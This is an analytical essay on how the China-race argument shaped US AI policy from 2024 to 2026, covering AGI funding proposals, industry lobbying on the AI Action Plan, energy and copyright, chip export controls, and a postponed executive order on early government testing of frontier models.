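On November 19, 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. The first was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to The Washington Times (2024). The commission used AGI to mean systems that would be at least as good as people at every mental task and would "usurp the sharpest human minds", MeriTalk reported. It wanted Congress to support leading AI, cloud and data center companies with long-term contracts, and it wanted the Pentagon to give the project priority for supplies.

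The commissioners did not identify a Chinese program of this kind. They described the two countries as "neck and neck", according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, but they were comparing several emerging technologies, with China ahead in some and America in others, so the description is weak evidence about AGI. The intelligence agencies had also found no evidence for Altman's earlier claim of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project".

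Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who advised the head of Palantir, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. If he is right, America has a good reason to want AGI, but his claim is not evidence that China was building it.

The comparison with the first atomic bombs is awkward because the original Manhattan Project continued even after American investigators in Europe had found, by the end of 1944, that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. American scientists had pressed for the project because they feared a German one.

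Congress did not fund the program, though a year later President Trump borrowed the comparison for a different project.

### DeepSeek's R1 and Biden's order

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. It did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it for free. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for R1's base model cost less than $6 million, not counting earlier experiments or the purchase of the chips. A week after the release, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

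David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Sacks said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same."

Trump had revoked the order on January 20, the day R1 came out and a week before it became news in Washington. The Republican platform had promised the repeal the previous July. R1 was therefore not the reason for the repeal, though it could still be evidence that the repeal was right.

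The order does not seem to have held American companies back. It mainly required developers to tell the government about their plans and safety tests when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It did not limit how capable a model could be. DeepSeek's published figures imply that it used about a thirtieth of that amount for the model underneath R1, so an American company training the same model would have had nothing to report. OpenAI released o1, the model DeepSeek was trying to match, while the order was in force.

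Trump's advisers later made a more careful claim in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), writing that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". Companies may well have feared later rules, but R1 cannot show how much those rules would have burdened them.

R1 was also an odd reason to build more data centers. Nvidia's shares fell because investors thought DeepSeek had shown that good models needed fewer chips. Supporters of building could answer that cheaper AI attracts more users, which increases the total number of chips needed. In its advice to the White House, OpenAI argued that lower prices lead to more use.

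### What OpenAI asked for

The White House asked the public what its AI plan should contain and received 10,068 relevant responses, according to NITRD, the federal office that published them. OpenAI's response, sent on March 13, 2025, came from Christopher Lehane (2025), its vice president for global affairs. He called R1 a "gauge" of the competition, warned that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing", and made five requests.

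Lehane wanted Washington to protect companies from state rules on frontier models if they joined a voluntary partnership with the federal government. He argued that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, which gives China an advantage. He is partly right, since a state can do little about a free model that people download from abroad. But OpenAI would save the same legal costs even if China had no AI industry. The China argument matters more to the voluntary part of the proposal, because without a rival to fear, it is hard to see why Congress should override states' safety rules without replacing them with binding federal ones.

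Lehane's export proposal sorted countries into three groups. Friendly countries could buy American AI chips without a national cap, while China would still be barred from advanced chips. He also wanted a coordinated ban on Huawei's chips. These requests make little sense without China, but they suited OpenAI too. He called DeepSeek "state-controlled", citing its duty under Chinese law to hand over user data. That duty is a good reason to keep DeepSeek's models out of a power station's control room, but it does not show that the state runs the company. DeepSeek was also giving away models that competed with products OpenAI sold.

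For infrastructure, Lehane asked for tax credits, loans, guarantees and government commitments to buy computing power. He also wanted special zones with faster permits, a law to speed up power lines and gas pipelines, and priority for data centers in buying scarce equipment such as transformers. He warned that investors' money would otherwise go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party.

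The case for faster permits is strong with or without China, because a transmission line can take ten years or more to complete. The case for public money is weaker. Lehane wrote that "hundreds of billions of dollars" were available to invest in AI projects. If so, the projects lacked sites and power rather than money. His case for helping smaller companies was stronger, because they cannot raise money as easily as Google or Microsoft.

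**Government use of AI.** He said the security approval that federal agencies require for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three in the private sector. He wanted a faster process and custom models trained on secret data. He mentioned China's ambitious targets for using AI in government, but the delay would be wasteful even if China had no such targets. OpenAI hoped to sell to these agencies, and one of his suggested criteria for fast approval was having a model ranked in the top 20 on a recognized test. OpenAI would easily have met that criterion, but a small specialist might not have.

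**Copyright.** Lehane's fifth request was that the government defend companies' ability to train models on copyrighted work.

Google asked for many of the same things. According to its summary of its submission, it wanted more energy, access to data for training, federal rules that override state ones on frontier AI, and simpler government purchasing. Maginative's *Google Pushes for Pro-Innovation AI Policy* reports that Google called energy the "core constraint" on expanding AI infrastructure. The companies' requests differed according to their interests. Google, which sells cloud computing abroad, stressed that export controls should not hurt American business and wanted agencies to buy from several suppliers whose products work together.

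Google's summary mentions a "global AI competition" but never names China. Its requests make sense without a rival, which suggests that the companies would have wanted most of these policies anyway. That doesn't count against the policies, but it means officials could have judged faster permits and purchases on their merits, without first deciding how dangerous China was.

### What the companies got

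The Trump administration published its plan, *Winning the Race*, on July 23, 2025. Trump also signed three AI orders that day, including one on permits for data centers. The plan is not binding, as McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* notes, so the orders and agency decisions that followed are better evidence of what changed.

| Request | Response |
|---|---|
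| Protection from state AI laws | The plan linked some federal money to states' AI rules; the order against state laws followed in December |
| Exemptions from environmental review | The permit order told agencies to use existing exemptions and create new ones |
| Loans, guarantees, tax incentives and purchase commitments | The permit order offered all of them |
| Faster power connections | The plan proposed grid upgrades; the Energy Department acted on approvals in October |
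| Easier government purchasing | The plan called for a common purchasing system and wide access for federal staff |
| Support for training on copyrighted work | Nothing in the plan |

The match is especially close on financing. Under the permit order, agencies can support projects with loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy what the projects produce, according to Columbia Law School's *President Trump Orders Expedited Permitting for Data Centers*. The law firm Pillsbury explains that data centers needing more than 100 megawatts of new power qualify, as do many of the energy projects that would serve them.

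This does not prove that OpenAI wrote the policy. Trump had declared an energy emergency on his first day in office, a little over seven weeks before the company's submission, and Biden had already ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centers. Trump revoked Biden's order because of its climate and diversity conditions, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), but kept the idea of using federal land. Both parties wanted the data centers but disagreed about what companies should do in return.

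Trump's version proposes much less environmental protection. It suggests a nationwide Clean Water Act permit that would let a company build a data center without notifying the government first, and it calls for cutting rules under the Clean Air Act. FedScoop's *Energy agenda for Trump AI plan* described this as chipping away at environmental protections. Environmental reviews can waste years, but they can also reveal that a site would drain a wetland, and the plan does not say how agencies should still catch such problems.

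The administration wanted every federal employee whose work could benefit from frontier language models to have access to them. That August, OpenAI began offering ChatGPT to agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Trump also required models bought by the government to be free from what the plan calls "top-down ideological bias". OpenAI had not requested that condition, which has more to do with American politics than with competition with China.

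In October, OpenAI (2025) told the White House it was pleased with the plan and with the Energy Department's move on power infrastructure, and asked for more.

### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI. He called it comparable to the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition". The department was to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform. It would then use the platform to train models for science and to build AI agents that could test hypotheses and help run experiments. Trump gave the department 270 days to show the platform working on at least one problem.

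Suppose researchers want a better battery material. A model trained on past experiments could pick the 50 most promising candidates out of a million. Robots could then make and test them, and the results would go back into the model. The Action Plan had already called for the automated laboratories and better scientific datasets that this process requires.

The commission had wanted a race to build AGI, whereas the Energy Department is mainly using the Genesis Mission to make its scientists more productive. The mission can be justified without the China argument, because results such as better batteries would be useful whatever China does. The argument may still have helped it win political support, because "Manhattan Project" sounds more urgent than "shared computing for laboratories".

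### China's power plants

The best case for building faster is about electricity. Trump's advisers wrote in the plan that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s "while China has rapidly built out their grid." They exaggerated the American stagnation. American electricity output more than doubled from 1975 to 2005, then stayed nearly flat for about 15 years.

They were right about China, which added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 while the United States added about 50. The comparison somewhat overstates China's lead, since more than four-fifths of its new capacity was wind and solar, which usually produce well below their maximum. But China's electricity use also grew by about 600 terawatt-hours that year, more than three times what Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated all American data centers had used in 2023.

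Lehane told Fox Business that America was ahead in talent and chips but that China's authoritarian system had helped it make quick progress on energy (*OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*). If companies can build a data center in two years but need ten to connect it to enough power, American chips may sit unused. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in November 2025 that his problem was now a shortage of powered buildings to plug chips into, rather than a shortage of chips.

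China has the opposite problem. It struggles to get the best chips, so its power plants do not yet give it a lead in AI. They would matter far more if Chinese companies learned to make good chips in large numbers. Because power lines take so long to build, America would have to start building them well before that happened. Doing so is reasonable insurance, since the lines would be useful even if China never caught up in chips.

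The administration did not copy what China built. Lehane had asked for faster approval of "solar arrays, wind farms, and nuclear reactors". The plan's section on the grid calls for keeping old plants open and for new geothermal and nuclear power, but mentions neither wind nor solar. A few weeks before publishing it, Trump had signed a tax law that ended credits for new wind and solar plants early. Data centers run all the time, which is a reason to want power that is available at night and in calm weather. But new reactors take many years to build, while a solar farm with batteries can be ready in two or three. If the administration had mainly feared falling behind China's power supply, it probably would not have made the quickest plants to build more expensive.

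### Prices, water and land

People who live near data centers have their own objections. PJM, which runs the power grid for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, pays power plants in advance to be available. The bill rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion for the year starting in June 2025, and the market's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of it to existing and expected data centers. Utilities pass such costs on to households, including those that never use AI.

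Data centers use little water compared with American farms, but water is also a local problem because some companies want to build them in deserts. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project after residents protested about water and electricity. In Virginia, opponents fought a plan for data centers on about 2,100 acres beside the Manassas Civil War battlefield, and a judge voided the county's approval that month. In Memphis, neighbors of an xAI data center complained about air pollution from the gas turbines the company had brought in for power.

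Federal permits had little to do with most of these disputes. City councils and county boards decide what people may build on private land, and state regulators strongly influence who pays for the grid. Trump could offer companies federal land and fewer federal reviews, but he could not order Tucson to accept a data center.

The China argument also does little to settle who should pay for the grid upgrades that data centers need. Suppose a data center needs a $300 million upgrade in an area with a million households. The utility can charge each household $300, or it can charge the company. America gets the same data center either way, unless the charge makes the company cancel it. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay rates high enough to cover the power costs of its data centers, which suggests at least one large company could afford to.

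Lehane complained that arguments over who pays for transmission lines delay construction. He was right, but a clear rule would end those arguments whether it made large users or households pay. Making large users pay might also speed up construction, because residents have less reason to fight a project that does not raise their bills.

### Copyright

AI companies train language models on huge collections of text, much of it under copyright. They rely on fair use, an American doctrine that sometimes lets people use copyrighted work without permission. Courts consider, among other things, how different the new use is and whether it harms the market for the original.

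Lehane argued that Chinese developers would have "unfettered access" to data regardless of the law. If American companies lost fair use, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over." He believed that the law already allowed training, and he asked the government to defend that view abroad and weigh in on lawsuits at home. *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) and Engadget's *OpenAI and Google ask for a government exemption* presented the companies as seeking an exception, which would have gone further than Lehane's request.

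Trump made the argument on the day he released the plan. He told an audience in Washington that a company could not be expected to pay for every article or book its AI had learned from, and that "China's not doing it."

China's 2023 rules on generative AI forbid developers to infringe intellectual property when they train models, and in 2024 a Guangzhou court held an AI service liable for producing pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. But outsiders can't easily check what Chinese companies train on, and Lehane may well be right that the rules don't stop them from infringing. The American companies Meta and Anthropic had both downloaded pirated books, so Chinese developers did not have the data advantage Lehane feared, at least up to then.

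A company without fair use could still buy licenses, as OpenAI had already done with the Associated Press and News Corp, but his argument also assumes it would have no data. Licensing text costs money and takes time, and a start-up might not manage it, but paying more for one input would not by itself end the race.

The first rulings in 2025 went in different directions:

- In February Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that Ross Intelligence had no fair-use defense for copying legal summaries to train a search tool that competed with their owner. Ross appealed.
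- In June Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.
- Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had made the wrong arguments. He thought that training without permission would be illegal in many cases, since a flood of AI-written books could ruin the market for human ones.

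These rulings came from trial courts, where Bibas was sitting temporarily, so they do not bind other judges. Appeals courts could still decide the question either way.

Chhabria also called the claim that copyright could stop AI "ridiculous", reasoning that companies expecting to earn billions or even trillions of dollars would find a way to pay authors if they really needed the books. The Anthropic settlement supports his view, since the company paid and went on building models.

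A stronger version of the companies' argument has little to do with China. In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, a comment to the White House, the law professor Sag (2025) wanted the plan to affirm fair use for training so that America could keep its lead. He found something like an international balance in how copyright law around the world treats such uses, though not a consensus. Japan and Singapore, for example, have written broad exceptions into their laws. If American courts banned unlicensed training, companies could move that work to a country that allows it, and American authors might gain very little.

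The companies also have good reason to fear damages. A court can award up to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately infringes. For the 500,000 books in Anthropic's settlement, that would come to $75 billion, enough to destroy most AI companies. Congress could remove this danger and still make companies pay for the books they train AI on, by writing a rule like the one for recorded music. Since 1909, American law has let musicians record a published song without the composer's permission if they pay a set fee.

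## Chip exports: one rival cited for opposite policies

At a conference in Washington in September 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that selling advanced AI chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls but wanted to spread American technology around the world. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, said he measured success against China by market share, which American companies can raise by selling more chips, including to China. All three wanted America to win, and Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) called the race an "all-purpose card" for almost any position on AI.

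Chip policy is the clearest example of officials citing China to justify opposite policies. President Biden's officials did so when they cut off chip sales to China, and President Trump's did so when they allowed some sales again.

### What the 2022 controls covered

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration restricted four kinds of exports at once, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains:

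- AI chips. Companies needed a license to sell China any chip that could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Officials told them to expect a refusal.
- Chip design. Chinese companies could no longer have high-end AI chips made in foreign factories that used American equipment, which in practice meant all advanced factories.
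- Factory equipment. American companies could not sell China the machines for making advanced processors and memory chips.
- Components. They also could not sell China the parts it would need to build such machines itself.

The 600-gigabyte threshold exempted ordinary products such as game consoles. A console needs a fast chip, but it doesn't have to link thousands of them, as a data center does to train a large model.

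Critics had warned that a ban on chips alone would backfire because Chinese AI companies would buy from Chinese chipmakers, which could use the money to improve until nobody in China needed Nvidia. CSIS thought this reasoning was sound and saw the other three restrictions as the answer, because Chinese chipmakers would gain customers but lack the tools to make chips as good as Nvidia's.

America had previously tried to stay about two generations ahead of China in chips. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said this was no longer enough and that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible", according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). The new controls went further than a wider lead required. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC had just begun to mass-produce a type of processor that Intel had been making since 2014, and the administration tried to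 shut down that production line too.

The chip restriction applied only to chips that met both thresholds, so Nvidia kept selling its best chips to China in versions with slower data exchange. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 2,048 of these slower chips, called H800s. Washington closed the loophole in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed a much weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the new limits.

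### Military power and AGI

The administration justified the 2022 controls mainly by military uses of AI. Alan Estevez, who ran the Commerce Department's export-control bureau under Biden, said in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* that AI would drive future military operations. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to give its armed forces access to the best commercial technology. In 2015 the Obama administration had stopped Intel from selling advanced processors to a Chinese military university, but the university got them through shell companies and built new supercomputers with them. By 2022, officials had concluded that they could keep chips from the Chinese military only by keeping them from everyone in China.

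According to Transformer, a second reason was the belief that the first country to achieve AGI would gain irreversible dominance. But Transformer also reports that leading officials grew more worried about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the controls. Concern about AGI therefore probably influenced the later rules more than the first one.

The last of Biden's rules, in January 2025, extended the limits on chip sales to much of the world. The reasoning, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), was that if AI could bring profound military and economic breakthroughs, America and its closest allies should keep physical control of the computers used to develop the most capable systems. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

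Transformer, citing Wired, traces much of the work on the controls to a few people who had overlapped at the White House science office and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They included Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to human survival at Oxford and served on Eric Schmidt's commission, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who became White House advisers. The commission had asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021.

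CSET and the research organization RAND both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, including ones caused by AI. The foundation also funded a program that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. It had given OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Transformer discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder, so it had a financial reason not to criticize the people it did.

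These connections help explain how an idea from a small group of researchers became policy, though even Pentagon officials who had never heard of AGI would have known the military argument.

### The case for keeping chips from China

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argued that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, because authoritarian governments could use it to conquer other countries and repress their own people. He proposed an "entente strategy", which he credited to a forthcoming RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported it. As more countries joined, even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually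 be better off giving up the contest than continuing it.

He hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. But Russia did not stay friendly for long, and China has far more money and engineers than Russia had then. Chinese leaders who read the essay would learn that the plan was to isolate them until they gave up.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and against America's own security interests, whatever one's ethical views. One serious problem is that military superiority through AI requires an AI that obeys its owners, and, as Arbel and Tokson point out, nobody yet knows how to ensure that a superintelligence would.

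Amodei became blunter once the Trump administration started to allow chip sales to China. In September 2025 he said that allowing them could be the "single most disastrous national security decision" of Trump's term, according to Axios (2025). His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, compares the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

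The essay also makes a more careful argument that an export ban only has to work until developers build powerful AI. Chips are the tightest bottleneck in building it, and China is several years behind in producing the best ones in large numbers. Amodei expects powerful AI to arrive within those years. Each generation of AI can help design the next, so whoever is ahead at that point may pull further away.

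Chhabra has made the same case since joining Anthropic. In December 2025, he told a Senate committee that chips and chipmaking tools were the most important factor under American control that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). He thought the Biden administration, in which he had served, had acted too slowly.

### The case for selling

David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser for much of this period, said America would win when "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." The stack consists of chips, the models that run on them and the applications built on the models. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reports that Krishnan defined winning in nearly the same way. In this race for diffusion, the country whose products spread furthest wins, regardless of which country builds the most capable model.

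Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." If he is right that no decisive breakthrough is near, the chip ban Amodei supports would have to last much longer, and China would have time to develop its own replacements for the chips it could not buy.

Sales could slow Chinese chipmaking through software as well as money. Programmers use a set of tools called CUDA to write programs for Nvidia's chips, which made up 95 percent of AI chip sales in China in 2022, according to an estimate quoted by CSIS. A company that switches to Huawei's chips has to rewrite much of its software and solve problems for which CUDA already offers free solutions. Most Chinese companies therefore have little reason to switch while they can still buy from Nvidia. If they lose that option, they have to switch, and the tools they write for Huawei's chips make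 switching easier for the next company.

ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) accepts a ban on sales to the Chinese military but calls a ban on the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". Sacks said in September 2025 that American chip companies must be free to sell abroad "albeit with security requirements", according to Inside Trade's *White House adviser* (2025). He told Bloomberg a few weeks later that he still considered himself "a China hawk".

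The stack argument is much stronger for sales to Brazil or Indonesia than to China. A Brazilian bank that buys American chips will probably use them to run someone else's model, perhaps an American one. Alibaba will use them to improve its own models, which compete with American models in Brazil. A sale to Alibaba can therefore raise America's share of the world's chips and lower its share of the world's models.

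| | Keep chips from China | Sell chips to China |
|---|---|---|
| What "winning" means | Building the most powerful AI before China does | Having most of the world use American chips, models and applications |
| What chips are for | Training systems that could decide a war or entrench a dictatorship | Tying customers to American technology |
| What China would do without them | Stay behind for several years, because it cannot make enough good chips | Buy from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which would improve faster |
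| Who profits | Anthropic and other developers that compete with Chinese models | Nvidia, AMD and the government, which takes a share |

Much of this disagreement is about when AGI will arrive. Suppose a ban would hold back Chinese AI until 2032, but would also push China to build a chip industry that served it better after 2032 than imports would have. If AGI arrives in 2029, the ban is a good policy. If it arrives in 2045, or never, America has given up sales and gained a stronger competitor. Two people who agree about the Chinese government could still choose opposite policies because they expect AGI at different times.

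### What Washington allowed, and when

In April 2025 the Trump administration banned Nvidia from selling even the H20 to China without a license, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in chips and orders it no longer expected to use. In July, after lobbying by Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, the administration said it would grant the licenses after all. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the U.S. government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales.

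Neither theory easily explains the payment. Giving the government 15 percent of the price did not remove any danger the H20 posed to American security, and if selling the chip helped America win, the government had no strategic reason to tax the sale.

Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. Sacks tended to think this meant China no longer needed American chips, while Transformer's *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda* suggested that Beijing was bluffing to get Washington to offer something better. Washington soon did, whatever Beijing's intent.

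In December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has more than six times the raw processing speed of the H20. On January 15, 2026, the Commerce Department published the terms, which Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) summarizes. Officials would judge each application separately instead of refusing it by default. A company's shipments to China could not exceed half of what it sold to American customers or reduce the supply available to those customers. Independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips first.

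The government also imposed a 25 percent tariff on the chips when they entered America on their way from Taiwan to China. The chips probably took this route because the Constitution allows tariffs on imports but forbids taxes on exports, which had made the 15 percent arrangement legally doubtful.

Jeffrey Kessler, who now runs the export-control bureau, said that selling the H200 under these conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." In July 2026 he testified that exports had been "minimal". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three unnamed people, reported that he had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Both accounts can be true, since Nvidia needed more than Washington's approval to export the chips.

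The United States approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the sales also depended on Beijing, which restricted the imports to make Chinese companies use Chinese processors. By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

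This weakens the theory that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American ones. A government that controls its imports can let in enough chips for its best AI companies and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei. Ten thousand H200s are nearly five times as many chips as DeepSeek used for its final training run in 2024. America then neither deprives Chinese AI companies of chips nor keeps Chinese chipmakers from growing.

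The ban's supporters have awkward evidence to explain too. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that their developers had trained them on Blackwell chips. Blackwell is newer and more powerful than the H200, and Washington has never allowed its sale to China. If the study is right, the controls have not kept Chinese developers from using Blackwell chips, and those developers still badly want American chips years after the ban was supposed to make them turn to Chinese ones.

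A Chinese company could legally get around export controls by renting time on Nvidia chips in a data center abroad, such as in Malaysia, instead of importing them. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. Companies headquartered outside the United States now need licenses to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China."

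The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies estimated the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data center revenue next year. Nvidia expected no effect on its total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips. Its licensed sales of the H200 and related chips to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October, or about $10 billion a year at that rate. If Jefferies is roughly right, the foreign data centers had become far more important than the direct sales that Washington had argued about for 18 months.

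The next day Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, Huang had resigned the week before over allegations about his private life, one of which concerned a woman whom American authorities are investigating over possible chip smuggling. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that in April he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country." His successors may simply have judged that Beijing would not let the chips in.

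Nvidia's halt did not change the government's policy, which still allows the sales under the January terms. That same week Trump told Fox News that America might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. His administration is divided, though all sides say they want to beat China. The State and Treasury departments helped draft the November rule, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict some of Nvidia's exports.

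### Who gains from each policy

Nvidia and AMD sell chips, so they have a direct financial interest in the argument for diffusion. Anthropic's interest in restricting exports is less direct. It sells access to its models, and its Chinese competitors would be weaker with fewer chips. American developers might also buy the chips that don't go to China.

Some of Anthropic's conduct has gone against its immediate interests. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies whose majority owners were based in China, wherever those companies operated, and lost customers as a result. That November Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months later Amodei published his comparison with North Korea, which a company that cared only about money would probably have withheld to avoid offending an investor.

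A trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft opposed stronger controls, although all three compete with Chinese AI companies. Sacks had invested in Meta, Amazon and xAI, according to Transformer. These companies could gain from weaker Chinese competitors, so his investments do not easily explain why he wanted to sell chips to China. Some people on each side profit from the policy they recommend, so their interests are a poor guide to which policy is better.

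### Controls and the room for caution

Export controls are a hard case for critics of the China argument. Controls are rules, and they have cost America's most valuable chipmaker billions of dollars, so they don't fit the critics' usual objection that companies cite China to escape rules. Critics also object that the argument pushes America to go faster, but controls slow China down, and they don't require its agreement.

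Chip controls might even let America be more careful. Amodei calls the time gained a "buffer" that democracies can "spend" on building AI with more attention to its risks. Aschenbrenner wanted to use part of a long lead in the same way. Someone who fears both China and careless AI companies could therefore support controls for both reasons. In September 2026, Amodei asked for tighter controls and a slower pace at the same time.

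The lead over China is useful as a buffer only if somebody uses it to work on safety. A single company can't safely slow down to do that while its American competitors keep going, which is why Amodei also wants common rules for the whole industry. Biden had a version of both policies, with chip controls from 2022 and light reporting duties for developers from 2023. Trump revoked the duties on his first day back in office and kept most of the controls. After that, a larger lead made it easier to slow down, but no federal rule required anyone to.

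Controls can also make it harder to persuade China to slow down. Amodei writes that he sees no way to convince authoritarian countries to stop, and a government that thinks America is trying to hold it back has less reason to agree. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, and China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to America was due to expire that month. But two days after Washington announced the rule, Xi welcomed Trump to Shenzhen with a hug. They held talks the next day, and the two sides promised to cooperate more on AI, according to the Chinese account in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

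## The 2026 order on testing frontier models and the calls for a slowdown

Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirements for AI developers in January 2025 and did not replace them with another federal rule. In May 2026 he was hours from signing a voluntary substitute when he postponed it, giving America's lead over China as his reason. Twelve days later he signed nearly the same text. By September the heads of several AI companies wanted to go further and slow AI development, and officials in Washington again cited China as a reason not to.

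### Why the White House wanted early access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was very good at finding security flaws in software. Whoever finds a flaw first can repair it or use it to break in, so Anthropic gave the model only to a small group of partners, such as large technology companies and banks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the outgoing head of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street firms to an urgent meeting to warn them. According to *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026), this alarm led some of Trump's allies to look for better ways to get such models to trusted security experts.

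The result was a seven-page draft order. After it leaked, Cai (2026) published it in *Read Trump's unsigned AI executive order*. Most of the draft concerned the government's own defenses. Agencies were to secure their networks, hire more specialists and set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would find and patch flaws together.

Under one section, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, would use secret tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model qualified and, if it did, give the government access up to 90 days early. "Trusted partners" would also get early access, so that a bank or a power company could repair its systems before attackers had the same tool.

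Participation was voluntary, and the drafters wrote that nothing in the section authorized a mandatory license for releasing a model. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) considered the draft about as modest as a federal measure on frontier models could be. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, they point out that some developers had already signed agreements with the Commerce Department to let it test models before release.

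### The morning of May 21

On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. About three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already in the air, it canceled the event.

Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. He said "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) quotes him as adding, "I really thought that could have been a blocker."

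David Sacks, who by then had left his job as Trump's AI adviser, had called the president that morning. A senior White House official told Politico that Sacks did so "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it". The official and another person said Sacks told Trump that companies were already cooperating and that government reviews before release would slow innovation and hurt America in its race with China. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) adds that White House officials had shown Sacks the order that week and thought he supported it.

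Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) says Zuckerberg and Sacks played key roles in lobbying Trump not to sign the order.

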